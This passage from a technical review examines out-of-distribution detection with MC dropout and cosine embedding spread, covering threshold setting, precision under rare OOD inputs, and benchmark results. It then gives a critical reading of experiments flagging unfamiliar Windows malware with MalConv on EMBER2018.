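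In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by 10 multiplies the logits on every pass by 10. Suppose two passes give logit gaps of 1 and 2 in favour of "malicious". Multiplying the input by 10 reduces the mutual information from 0.018 to about 0.00002, because both probabilities are then almost exactly 1. If the gaps are instead −1 and 1, the mutual information rises from 0.111 to nearly 0.693, the maximum in nats. Moving an input further out in the same direction therefore makes the mutual information depend only on how the passes divide between the two labels. If all passes favour the same label, it goes to zero, even though the logits move further apart.

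The softmax function can also hide the convexity problem. If two clusters belong to different classes, the decision boundary usually runs through the gap between them. Mutual information may then peak in the gap even though the variance of the logits doesn't. A detector that flags inputs there may be responding to the boundary rather than to the lack of training data. A better test also includes unfamiliar inputs that the classifier labels confidently.

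### Would exact inference be enough?

Many of these criticisms compare MC dropout with the exact posterior, but even that doesn't always become more uncertain away from the data. Foong and colleagues note that exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance. Take the model $y = wx$ plus noise with a variance of 1, a standard normal prior on $w$, and ten training points, five at $x = -2$ and five at $x = 2$. The exact posterior variance of the prediction is

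$$\frac{x^2}{1 + \sum_n x_n^2} = \frac{x^2}{41}$$

This is 0.098 at the training points, 0.024 at $x = 1$ and zero at $x = 0$, in the middle of the gap. The calculation is correct. The model only allows straight lines through the origin, so its prediction at $x = 0$ is fixed.

Exact inference therefore increases uncertainty away from the data only if the model and prior allow plausible functions to differ there. Choosing a suitable prior for a neural network is difficult. Foong and colleagues mention the common choice of a standard normal prior for every weight. In a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, this prior gives outputs with a standard deviation of about 1,000 before any training, which is far too large for normalised data.

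Exact inference would help with the unused Android permission in the earlier example, but it could also make the classifier less accurate. If the permission has nothing to do with malware, its random weights, drawn from the prior, would disturb the predictions for otherwise familiar apps.

Some OOD inputs cannot be detected by any method. Suppose 30% of the files in a new malware family have features with exactly the same distribution as those of familiar files, while the other 70% can be distinguished perfectly. The best possible AUC is then $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. Training a detector without OOD examples also requires an assumption about where they will appear. If the detector accepts some kinds of files that are unlike its training data, a new family of one of those kinds could go unnoticed.

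Li and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that uncertainty about the label doesn't measure how unfamiliar an input is. If a new ransomware family reuses the encryption code of an old one, a good classifier should label the new family's files as malicious with little uncertainty. Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty about the label could then be close to zero, and the detector would fail to flag the family as new.

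## Setting the alarm threshold and testing on images and text

An uncertainty score becomes an alarm only when the builder sets a threshold for it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, write the rule as

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ 0 & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

where $S(x)$ is the score, $\lambda$ is the threshold and an output of 1 means OOD. The builder can choose $\lambda$ by looking only at the scores of familiar inputs. The alternative is to train a small second classifier on a few labeled OOD examples, so that it combines several scores into one before applying the threshold.

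### Setting the threshold from familiar inputs

Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, rank each new input's score against the scores of a validation set of familiar inputs. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the validation scores gives a false-positive rate of about 1%, as long as later familiar inputs resemble the validation set. They use a distance score, but the same procedure works for mutual information or any other score. Because it uses no OOD examples, it doesn't measure recall, so the threshold could catch 90% of OOD files or only 5%.

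Low false-positive rates require a large validation set. With 10,000 validation files, a threshold for a rate of 1% has 100 files above it, but a threshold for 0.1% has only ten. A count of ten typically varies by about three between samples, so the true rate could easily be 0.07% or 0.13%. For a limit of 0.001%, even 100,000 files would leave only one above the threshold. The builder must also keep these files out of the network's training data, because the network's uncertainty is usually lower on files it was trained on, which would make the threshold too low.

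Many papers report a detector's performance at one fixed threshold as FPR@95, but they don't all define it the same way. Zhang and colleagues (2023) set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of OOD inputs, then measure the false-alarm rate, which is the share of familiar inputs it also flags. In an earlier version of their benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), familiar inputs are the positive class, so FPR@95 is instead the share of OOD inputs that pass as familiar when 95% of familiar inputs pass.

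A detector with a high AUC can still have a high false-alarm rate. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) tested a random forest that flags medical scans unlike those used to train a tumour-finding network. On the harder OOD scans, the forest had AUCs of 0.958 and 0.933, but its false-positive rates were 15.2% and 25.5% at a true-positive rate of 95%.

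### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 file in 500 is OOD, close to the share of files from unseen malware families in Nguyen and colleagues' Windows test set. A batch of 10,000 files then contains 20 OOD files and 9,980 familiar ones. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% raises 16 true alarms and 1,996 false ones, so about one alarm in 126 is correct.

The same detector would look much better on a test set with equal numbers of OOD and familiar files, where 80% of its alarms would be correct. If $\pi$ is the share of OOD files, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

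$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

With $\pi = 0.002$ and a recall of 80%, the false-positive rate has to fall to 0.16% before half the alarms are correct.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve as more informative than the AUC because it accounts for precision. On some easy pairs of image datasets, an ensemble matched the AUC of the paper's proposed method but had a lower precision-recall area. However, this measure depends on the share of OOD inputs. Random scores give an area of about 0.5 on a balanced test set but only 0.002 when 1 file in 500 is OOD. A precision-recall area from a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in use.

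### Training a second classifier

With a second classifier, Nguyen and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold for each score. Their logistic regression turns the weighted sum of the scores $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{OOD}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 s_1 + \cdots + w_m s_m)}}$$

They rescale each score to run from 0 to 1 on the training data, and they penalise large weights. They choose the strength of the penalty by training on two thirds of the examples and testing on the remaining third, in rotation. Their random forest has 500 trees and can also use scores that matter only in combination.

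The second classifier is trained on equal numbers of familiar and OOD examples, so its probabilities are far too high when OOD files are rare. If 1 file in 500 is OOD, the builder has to divide the classifier's odds by 499. An output of 0.5 then means a probability of only 0.2%, and a file has an even chance of being OOD only when the output is 0.998. In a random forest of 500 trees with one vote each, 499 would have to vote for OOD. This correction assumes that the classifier was well calibrated on the balanced data, and ten examples of each class are too few to guarantee that.

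An alarm may still be worthwhile at a lower probability. If missing an OOD file is 100 times as bad as examining a false alarm, the builder should flag every file whose real probability of being OOD is above about 1%, which corresponds to an output of 0.83.

Fitting the second classifier takes fewer OOD examples than checking it. If the true recall is 80%, an estimate from ten further OOD files has a standard error of 13 percentage points, compared with 4 points for an estimate from 100 files.

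### Tests on images

For the image tests, Nguyen and colleagues trained the LeNet5 digit classifier for 100 epochs. As in their comparison of the two distances, they trained the second classifier on one OOD dataset and tested it on another. The three datasets were notMNIST (letters), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). They trained the second classifier on 1,000, 100 or 10 examples of each class and repeated every experiment 100 times, with a new random selection each time.

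Testing on a different OOD dataset is important because a real detector will meet kinds of input that its builder didn't have. Zhang and colleagues point out that the first version of their benchmark let OOD training and test classes overlap. That turned OOD detection into ordinary classification, since the detector only had to recognise classes it had already seen.

In the ordinary network, cosine spread improved the AUC in all six combinations at every number of examples. For example, the AUC of a random forest trained on 1,000 pictures of clothing and tested on Japanese characters rose from 0.960 to 0.979. The table gives the average AUC over the six combinations for the ordinary network and for one with spectral normalisation.

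| Network | Second classifier | Examples per class | Output scores only | With cosine spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 0.967 | 0.980 |
| Ordinary | Logistic regression | 10 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Ordinary | Random forest | 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.983 |
| Ordinary | Random forest | 10 | 0.942 | 0.967 |
| Spectral normalisation | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
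| Spectral normalisation | Logistic regression | 10 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Spectral normalisation | Random forest | 1,000 | 0.979 | 0.986 |
| Spectral normalisation | Random forest | 10 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

The small increase from 0.960 to 0.979 could matter at a strict threshold. If the scores of familiar and OOD inputs followed normal distributions with equal variance, recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would rise from 27% to 42%. In the batch of 10,000 files, the detector would catch about eight of the 20 OOD files instead of five, with ten false alarms either way. Real scores are rarely normally distributed, so a builder should measure recall directly at the intended threshold. Nguyen and colleagues report no such figures for images.

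In the ordinary network, a random forest with cosine spread and ten examples ranked inputs better than one with 1,000 examples and no spread. But its accuracy was lower, at 90.7% against 91.6%, so its threshold was worse. In general, accuracy also improved less than the AUC. When logistic regression was trained on 1,000 letters and tested on Japanese characters, adding spread raised the AUC from 0.960 to 0.966 but lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 89.3%. A threshold that suits one kind of OOD input may not suit another, even if the ranking is good for both.

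Cosine spread helps less when the network uses spectral normalisation. With 1,000 examples, the gain from adding spread to logistic regression fell from 0.013 to less than 0.001, and in one of the six combinations adding spread slightly lowered the AUC. Logistic regression on the normalised network's three output scores also did marginally better than any detector built on the ordinary network. Someone who can retrain the network might therefore get most of the benefit without measuring spread. Random forests still gained from adding spread, especially with ten examples.

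### Tests on text

The gains were larger on written language. Nguyen and colleagues trained Char-CNN, a network that reads individual characters, to distinguish French, Spanish, German, English, Italian and Portuguese. They cut or padded each text to 200 characters and removed accents. The OOD languages were Basque, Polish, Luganda, Finnish, Tongan and Xhosa, which all use the Latin alphabet, so they couldn't be identified by an unfamiliar script. The researchers trained the second classifier on one OOD language and tested it on the other five, with 10 to 100 examples of each class.

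Across these tests, cosine spread raised the AUC by 0.06 on average and by 0.15 at most. Random forests gained about 0.08 on average and logistic regression about 0.04. More examples usually made little difference. With Basque as the training language, logistic regression without spread had an AUC of 0.878 with ten examples and 0.888 with 100.

The choice of training language mattered more. Without spread, a random forest trained on 100 Tongan texts had an AUC of only 0.765, while forests trained on the other five languages had AUCs between 0.862 and 0.870. Adding spread raised the Tongan result to 0.915, the largest gain in the experiment. Tongan texts may produce different uncertainty scores from texts in the other languages, which would make a rule learned from them transfer poorly.

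When logistic regression had ten examples, the standard deviations for Tongan were larger than the effect, contrary to Nguyen and colleagues' statement that they are much smaller than the effects in all their experiments. Adding spread raised the average AUC by 0.089, from 0.791 to 0.880, but the standard deviations over the 100 repeats were 0.244 without spread and 0.125 with it. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, a standard deviation of 0.244 around 0.791 means that at least one of the detectors without spread had an AUC below 0.55, close to chance. The image tests also contain exceptions. When logistic regression was trained on ten pictures of clothing and tested on Japanese characters, the gain was 0.004 and the standard deviations were 0.024 and 0.035.

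The average gain for Tongan is probably real, because averaging over 100 repeats reduces the error of each mean to a tenth of the standard deviation across repeats. But a builder with ten OOD examples gets only one such detector, and can't tell from the average whether it is good. In this case, cosine spread made a bad result less likely but still possible.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared Basque with Catalan. They expected Catalan to look more familiar because it is closely related to several of the training languages, while Basque has no known relatives. They report that the size of the cosine-spread features reflects this difference, whereas mutual information hardly distinguishes the two languages. However, they show this with histograms and give no measure of separation, and they describe the overlap between the two languages as high in the caption. This is weak evidence that cosine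 spread measures how unfamiliar a language is.

Sjögren and Trygg tested MC dropout on a different language task, training a network to label the part of speech of each word in a standard English corpus. They used tweets and random sequences of words as OOD inputs. MC dropout, with 30 passes and predictive entropy, gave what they call fair results. So did the ordinary softmax baseline, which had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.66 on tweets. Their own method, which measures how far an input's embedding lies from a plane fitted to the training embeddings, reached at least 0.80. To make the comparison, they had to add dropout to the network, which made its labels less accurate.

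### Fitting a detector without OOD examples

Nguyen and colleagues also tried two outlier detectors trained only on familiar digits. An Isolation Forest splits the data at random values and treats points as outliers if it takes few splits to separate them from the rest. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around most of the familiar data. The linear version they used instead learns a plane with most of that data on one side. Both detectors took the same scores as input as the second classifier.

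| Detector | OOD test set | AUC without spread | AUC with spread | Accuracy without spread | Accuracy with spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | Kuzushiji-MNIST | 0.876 | 0.858 | 0.804 | 0.618 |
| Isolation Forest | notMNIST | 0.842 | 0.869 | 0.766 | 0.632 |
| Isolation Forest | Fashion-MNIST | 0.861 | 0.883 | 0.791 | 0.650 |
| One-class SVM | Kuzushiji-MNIST | 0.556 | 0.191 | 0.540 | 0.253 |
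| One-class SVM | notMNIST | 0.533 | 0.307 | 0.523 | 0.336 |
| One-class SVM | Fashion-MNIST | 0.526 | 0.212 | 0.515 | 0.263 |

Adding spread made the Isolation Forest much less accurate on all three datasets, although its AUC rose on two of them. On those two, it ranked the inputs better, but its threshold was worse.

The SVM's ranking was reversed, probably because a linear one-class SVM separates the familiar data from the origin with a plane and flags points on the origin's side. OOD inputs have larger spreads, which move them away from the origin and further into the region the SVM accepts as familiar. Reversing its score would give AUCs of 0.81, 0.69 and 0.79, but a builder without OOD examples couldn't tell from the output that the score needed reversing.

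Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a detector needs some OOD data to choose the threshold and that ten examples are enough for a large improvement. The improvement is clear, since logistic regression with ten examples had an average AUC of 0.970 with spread. It is less certain that OOD data is necessary. They didn't report results for a threshold set at a percentile of the familiar scores, which might have corrected the Isolation Forest's low accuracy. Neither outlier detector uses the builder's knowledge that only high uncertainty is suspicious. A fairer test would compare the second classifier with a percentile threshold on a single score, such as mutual information.

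### Results on larger image datasets

MNIST is a very easy dataset, and LeNet5 is tiny by current standards. Larger comparisons of Bayesian methods on shifted and OOD data go back at least to a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues cite. More recent benchmarks usually separate near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, from far-OOD inputs, which are clearly different from it. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because it contains similar photographs of other things. Pictures of digits or textures are far-OOD.

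*OpenOOD* compared MC dropout with a single network's softmax baseline and with an ensemble. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *probly*, with mutual information as the MC dropout score. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUCs, in that order.

| Study | Training data | MC dropout | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenOOD* | MNIST | 0.915 / 0.971 | 0.915 / 0.985 | 0.961 / 0.994 |
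| *OpenOOD* | CIFAR-10 | 0.873 / 0.904 | 0.869 / 0.896 | 0.906 / 0.932 |
| *OpenOOD* | CIFAR-100 | 0.801 / 0.794 | 0.801 / 0.776 | 0.827 / 0.807 |
| Hofman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.838 / 0.894 | 0.872 / 0.912 | 0.901 / 0.928 |
| Hofman and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.773 / 0.780 | 0.777 / 0.779 | 0.783 / 0.820 |

MC dropout did better than the single network in four of these ten comparisons, worse in four and equally well in two. On this evidence, many passes with dropout aren't reliably better at finding OOD images than one ordinary pass. The MNIST row is especially relevant to the smaller tests because its near-OOD images come from notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues compared cosine spread only with other scores from the same dropout passes, so they didn't show how much the passes contributed.

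The comparison by Hofman and colleagues changes both the network and the score, since a single network has no mutual information. The lower AUC on CIFAR-10 could come from either change. They also compared three scores on the same CIFAR-10 dropout networks. Against CIFAR-100, mutual information had an AUC of 0.838, and a score based on the variance of the probabilities had 0.816. A third score, which is zero whenever every pass gives the same class the highest probability, had only 0.608. Most images get the same label on every pass whether or not they are familiar, so a detector shouldn't rely on label changes alone.

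None of these benchmarks tests cosine spread, and some setups would produce little of it. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), for example, adds a single dropout layer before the final layer, so the spread at every earlier layer is zero.

MC dropout can do worse the more closely OOD images resemble the training data. *VOLTA* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.842 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, almost the same as Hofman and colleagues found. But when it used half the classes of Tiny ImageNet for training and the other half as OOD inputs, the AUC for MC dropout was 0.551, barely above chance. *VOLTA*'s own method reached only 0.571, so the difficulty wasn't specific to dropout. Detecting a new malware family that reuses much of an old one's code may be more like this case than like telling clothing from digits.

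Inputs far from the training data can also go undetected. Sjögren and Trygg trained a network on Fashion-MNIST without its three shoe classes. Both MC dropout and the softmax baseline failed to detect images of random noise in which every pixel had one of two extreme values. Such images have large input values, so the scaling effect described earlier may have made the predictions confident.

### How the choice of data affects the result

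Tests on larger datasets also give some evidence of how much OOD training examples help. Outlier exposure uses these examples to train the main network to give roughly equal probabilities to every class when an input is OOD. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, outlier exposure raised the near-OOD AUC over the softmax baseline from 0.880 to 0.948 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.803 to 0.883 on CIFAR-100. On a 200-class part of ImageNet, the near-OOD AUC rose only from 0.833 to 0.848, and the far-OOD AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.890.

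*OpenOOD* had found the opposite a year earlier. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure had a near-OOD AUC of 0.764, against 0.869 for the softmax baseline. That test used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set as OOD examples, including images of familiar classes. The 2023 benchmark first removed classes related to the training data. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so this may not fully explain the reversal, but it is a reason to check a small set of OOD examples by hand. If two of ten are familiar, a fifth of the second classifier's OOD training examples are mislabeled.

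Test sets must be chosen with the same care. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 1,200 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR-10, since a detector shouldn't be penalised for accepting a familiar object. They also left out two older OOD datasets whose images contained obvious processing artefacts, because a detector could flag those images by the artefacts alone. A malware test set would have the same problem if one tool had packed or renamed all its OOD files.

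The familiar half of the test set can also be too easy, because most benchmarks take familiar images from the same source as the training data. Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected images of the same classes, which a detector should still accept, and report that these were a significant challenge for every method they tested. Their main results don't include MC dropout (the "MCD" listed there is a different method), so they don't show how much its performance would drop. For a malware detector, the corresponding test would include new releases of ordinary software among the familiar files. Without them, the measured false-positive rate may be much lower than the rate in use.

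## Flagging unfamiliar Windows malware

Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested cosine spread on Windows malware with the same scores and second classifiers as for images and text, but detection was much harder. With 100 labeled examples of each class, the best AUC was 0.793 for malware from new families and 0.839 for a collection of Brazilian malware. With the same number of examples, every image detector that used spread reached at least 0.949.

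### How MalConv reads a program

Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, designed MalConv to classify Windows programs from their raw bytes, without running them. A program can be more than two million bytes long and its parts can come in almost any order, so the network has to recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. It works in four steps:

1. An embedding layer replaces each byte with a short learned vector. Using the byte's numerical value would imply that byte 65 is more like byte 66 than byte 200, which isn't generally true.
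2. A convolutional layer applies 128 filters to successive blocks of 500 bytes. A learned gate, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, scales each filter's response.
3. Max-pooling keeps only the strongest response of each filter over the whole file.
4. Fully connected layers turn the remaining 128 numbers into a prediction.

A file of two million bytes has 4,000 blocks, but each filter's final value comes from only one of them, so the prediction uses at most 128 blocks, or 64,000 bytes, about 3% of the file. Raff and colleagues preferred this to averaging because malicious code can be a small part of an otherwise ordinary program, and an average would dilute it. After training on 400,000 files, MalConv had an AUC of 0.958 on files from the same antivirus company and 0.985 on a separate public collection. Newer detectors that read raw bytes increasingly use Transformers, the type of network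 behind current language models, according to the literature review in *Bytes to Threats* (2026).

Max-pooling also limits what MC dropout can detect. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, dropout starts at the fully connected layers, so all 32 passes over a file use the same 128 max-pooled numbers. At a dropout rate of 0.1, each pass drops about 13 of them. Suppose a new ransomware program contains a lot of standard library code, and none of its new code produces any filter's strongest response. The 128 numbers then come entirely from familiar code, and more passes can't show that the rest of the program is new.

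### EMBER2018 and its family labels

Nguyen and colleagues trained their network on EMBER2018, a public dataset of Windows programs scanned in or before 2018 by VirusTotal, an online service that checks files with about 70 antivirus products. The dataset has 600,000 labeled training files and 200,000 test files, and half of each set is malicious. Every test file first appeared after all the training files, so even the familiar half of an OOD test includes some change over time. EMBER2018 contains extracted features instead of the programs themselves, so training MalConv on it requires downloading 1.1 terabytes of files from VirusTotal.

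The family labels come from AVClass, a program that reconciles the names different antivirus products give the same file. It removes generic words such as "trojan", merges known aliases and picks the name most products agree on. Disagreements between products make family labels noisy. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) shows what such names look like with an invented scan report, in which one product identifies a file as "Nemucod" and another as "cryxos".

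For their new-family test, Nguyen and colleagues counted a file as OOD if AVClass's most likely family for it did not occur in the training set. Only 363 of the 200,000 test files met this condition, and some of those may not belong to new families. Antivirus companies may detect a family under a generic name for months before giving it its own name, or AVClass may miss an alias. If a fifth of the 363 files came from familiar families and looked just like other files from those families, even an otherwise perfect detector would have an AUC of only 0.9.

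### Results with and without cosine spread

The second OOD collection came from a Brazilian financial institution. Nguyen and colleagues used only malware that VirusTotal had first seen before 2012.

They trained MalConv for five epochs, then trained the second classifier on 25, 50 or 100 OOD files and the same number of in-distribution files, again with 100 repeats. The table gives the results for 100 files of each type, with the standard deviation over the repeats after each AUC.

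| OOD files | Second classifier | AUC without spread | AUC with spread | Recall without spread | Recall with spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New families | Logistic regression | 0.789 ± 0.007 | 0.793 ± 0.008 | 0.704 | 0.718 |
| New families | Random forest | 0.757 ± 0.011 | 0.791 ± 0.011 | 0.735 | 0.784 |
| Brazilian | Logistic regression | 0.685 ± 0.007 | 0.741 ± 0.023 | 0.645 | 0.620 |
| Brazilian | Random forest | 0.724 ± 0.016 | 0.839 ± 0.010 | 0.693 | 0.797 |

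On new families, adding spread raised the random forest's AUC by 0.034, but this only brought it level with logistic regression without spread, which had an AUC of 0.789. Adding spread to logistic regression raised its AUC by 0.004, less than the standard deviation. This is another exception to Nguyen and colleagues' claim that the standard deviations are much smaller than the effects.

A builder would normally use whichever classifier works better, so it makes sense to compare the best AUC with spread to the best AUC without it:

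| Examples per class | New families, without spread | New families, with spread | Brazilian, without spread | Brazilian, with spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.789 | 0.793 | 0.724 | 0.839 |
| 50 | 0.786 | 0.783 | 0.705 | 0.813 |
| 25 | 0.778 | 0.770 | 0.679 | 0.776 |

With 50 or 25 examples, the best detector of new families did slightly better without spread. Spread consistently improved OOD detection only for the random forest, although Nguyen and colleagues write that it did so across their malware experiments. On the Brazilian files, spread raised the best AUC by about 0.1 at every number of examples tested.

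The differences on new families are also small compared with the uncertainty from having so few files. Training uses 100 of the 363 files, which leaves 263 for testing. An AUC of about 0.79 measured on 263 OOD files has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The comparison between the detectors with and without spread is more precise because both are tested on similar files, but a difference of 0.004 could easily disappear with another set of new families.

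### How many false alarms?

The random forest with spread found 78% of the new-family files, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many familiar files it flagged. The AUC gives a rough lower limit. A receiver operating characteristic curve is normally concave, so if it passes through a point with false-positive rate $f$ and recall $r$, it can't go below the straight lines from that point to the two ends of the curve. The area under those lines is $(1 + r - f)/2$. The AUC must be at least as large, which gives

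$$f \ge 1 + r - 2 \times \mathrm{AUC}$$

For the random forest with spread, the false-positive rate was therefore at least about 20% on new families and 12% on the Brazilian files. These limits are approximate because real curves can have small dents.

On the EMBER2018 test set, a false-positive rate of 20% means about 40,000 false alarms for 285 correct ones. Analysts couldn't examine that many files. Raff and colleagues cite an estimate that characterising a single program by hand can take more than 10 hours.

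A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss most of the unfamiliar files. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, as in the earlier calculation for images, the best detectors would find about 3% of new-family files and 5% of Brazilian files at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That is about ten of the 363 new-family files, with 200 false alarms. The real figures could be better or worse, but an AUC of about 0.8 gives little reason to expect good recall at the low false-positive rates that antivirus products need.

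### Unfamiliar or just malicious?

All the OOD files were malicious, but Nguyen and colleagues don't state whether the in-distribution files included benign programs. If those files came from the whole EMBER2018 test set, about half were benign. The second classifier could then score well partly by separating malware from benign programs, which MalConv already does without an OOD detector. A score that separated malware from benign programs perfectly but couldn't distinguish new malware families from old ones would have an AUC of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

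This could also explain some of the benefit of cosine spread. The three output scores don't depend on which label the network predicts. A file with a 1% probability of being malicious, for example, has the same predictive entropy as one with a 99% probability. Cosine spread isn't symmetric in this way, so if benign programs tend to have a different spread from malware, adding it gives the second classifier information about the label. The AUC can then rise even if spread is no higher for new families than for old ones.

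The overall AUC limits how bad this problem could be. With equal numbers of benign and malicious in-distribution files, it is the average of the AUC against benign files and the AUC against familiar malware. The AUC against benign files can't exceed 1, so the AUC against familiar malware is at least $2 \times \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{overall}} - 1$. For the best detectors with spread, this minimum is 0.59 on new families and 0.68 on the Brazilian files, so even in the worst case they were somewhat better than chance at telling unfamiliar malware from familiar malware. Without spread, the minimums are 0.58 and 0.45, so the result on the Brazilian files may have been no better than chance.

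Reporting separate AUCs for benign files and familiar malware would show how well the detector distinguishes new malware families from each. Both figures are useful to people building detectors, because an analyst looking for new families needs to rule out known malware as well as ordinary software.

### What the Brazilian result can show

The Brazilian files differ from the EMBER2018 files in region, target and age. They first appeared on VirusTotal at least six years before the end of the EMBER2018 collection period. Compilers, software libraries and the tools for disguising malware changed during that time. The detector may therefore be responding to old software rather than to anything specific to Brazilian banking malware.

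MalConv can easily pick up clues to a program's age. Raff and colleagues traced which blocks of 224 programs contributed to its predictions and found that about 60% lay in the header, the part of a Windows program that describes the rest of the file. The header also records the program's build date and the tools used to build it, although malware writers can falsify this information. Raff and colleagues also report that models trained on a common type of public collection learned to recognise programs from Microsoft instead of benign programs. A second classifier trained on Brazilian files could likewise learn to recognise files from before 2012.

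Nguyen and colleagues could have checked this by running the detector on malware from other countries from the same years. If it flagged those files just as often, age would be the likely explanation. Running it on harmless programs from before 2012 would show whether old software also causes false alarms. In actual use, the unfamiliar files a detector encounters are usually newer than its training data, not older.

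Both malware tests also call for caution because Nguyen and colleagues split each OOD collection at random, training the second classifier on one part and testing it on the rest. For images and text, they trained it on one OOD dataset or language and tested it on others. In the Brazilian test, the classifier had already learned from up to 100 Brazilian files before it was tested on the rest. In the new-family test, files from the same family could be in both parts, much like the overlapping classes in the first OpenOOD benchmark.

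The random split may have helped the random forest in particular, because a forest can learn that a narrow range of spread is typical of Brazilian files, whether that range is above or below the values for familiar files. Its gain of 0.115 therefore doesn't show that unfamiliar malware has a higher spread. This doesn't matter to a builder who has already found 100 files from an attack and wants to find more like them, but the result is weak evidence of how well the method would detect malware of a kind that nobody has identified yet. A better test would be to train the second classifier on the Brazilian files and test it on the new families, or to train it on some new families and test it on others.

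### Dropout under strict false-alarm limits

A year earlier, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) used a dropout version of MalConv for ordinary malware detection on EMBER2018, with 16 passes per file. Their recall and false-positive figures are for classifying files as malicious, not for flagging them as unfamiliar.

Averaging the 16 passes gave an average recall of 41% over all false-positive rates up to 0.1%, compared with 33% for a typical single pass. But dropout adds random noise to a single pass, so the comparison doesn't show how much better 16 passes are than one pass with dropout switched off.

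They also tried using uncertainty to adjust the prediction. If $\hat y$ is the average probability that a file is malicious, the simplest version of the adjustment is

$$\hat y_{\text{adj}} = \hat y + \alpha_1 u_{\text{epis}} + \alpha_2 u_{\text{alea}}$$

where $u_{\text{epis}}$ is mutual information and $u_{\text{alea}}$ is expected entropy. They chose the two coefficients to maximise recall at a given false-positive rate on validation data. Two more flexible versions apply an exponential function to the uncertainties or use different coefficients for high and low probabilities.

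Nguyen and colleagues found that the adjustments gave a statistically significant improvement across all their models and datasets, but the gains for MalConv were tiny. With a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best version raised recall from 49.98% to 50.23%. It detected 250 more of the 100,000 malicious test files, with 82 false positives instead of 81. With a target of 0.01%, recall rose from 24.22% to 24.34%.

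The best-known result of the 2021 study came from averaging five separately trained networks, not from dropout. On a dataset of 20 million files from the security company Sophos, this raised recall from 0.69 to 0.80 at a false-positive rate of 0.001%.

Nguyen and colleagues' advice on evaluation also applies to OOD detectors. Earlier malware studies typically chose the threshold on the test set, which a builder can't do in practice. Choosing it on validation data instead changed the recall at a given false-positive rate by more than 30% in some cases. They also warn that an estimate is unlikely to be accurate if the number of test files times the target false-positive rate is below 100. Their own EMBER2018 results at 0.01% fall below that minimum, since 200,000 test files times 0.0001 is 20.

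The 2021 study also compared the uncertainty of the 363 new-family files with that of malware from familiar families. Both groups were malicious, so this comparison avoids the problem of benign files in the later test. With MalConv, most familiar malware had low uncertainty and most new-family malware had high uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues show this in graphs and give no AUC, so it is hard to tell how many files a detector could separate. Misclassified files also had higher uncertainty, so some new-family files may have scored high because they were hard to classify, as some files from familiar families are.

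Dropout worked less well with a simpler model, a logistic regression whose inputs indicate which of 94,225 eight-byte sequences occur in a file. The new families mostly did not have higher uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such a simple model limits how much the predictions can disagree. Another possible reason is that, in the variance formula for a single unit, only the sequences present in a file contribute to the variance. A new program that contains few of the known sequences may therefore produce less disagreement than a familiar one.

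Nguyen's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty for Malware Detection and Cyber Defense*, also used uncertainty to reduce the computing time needed for dynamic analysis, which means running a file in an isolated environment and recording what it does. A weak OOD detector may be better suited to choosing files for dynamic analysis than to alerting analysts. A higher false-positive rate may be acceptable there, because each false alarm takes some computing time instead of hours of an expert's work.

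### Work since 2022

No one appears to have published a replication or reuse of cosine embedding spread since 2022, for malware or any other data, although a search of preprints may have missed one. The closest related work is *Unveiling the Potential of Probabilistic Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), which trains a network to output a distribution over embeddings for each image and uses the variance of that distribution as an OOD score. In some image tests, the score matched or beat detectors that need class labels. But the study doesn't test embedding spread, because its network learns to predict the variance instead of producing it by dropping units.

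Research on uncertainty for Windows malware has continued with other methods. For example, in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025) used ensembles to decide which predictions to reject on three Windows datasets. They did not test MC dropout.

EMBER2024 would allow a better test of MC dropout on new families. Joyce and colleagues collected data on 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024. Files from the first 52 weeks form the training set, and files from the last 12 weeks form the test set. They removed near-duplicates within each week and labeled a file malicious only if at least five unrelated antivirus products detected it. A newer program, ClarAVy, assigns each family label with a confidence score, so researchers can leave out doubtful cases. However, about 16% of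 the malicious training and test files have no family label.

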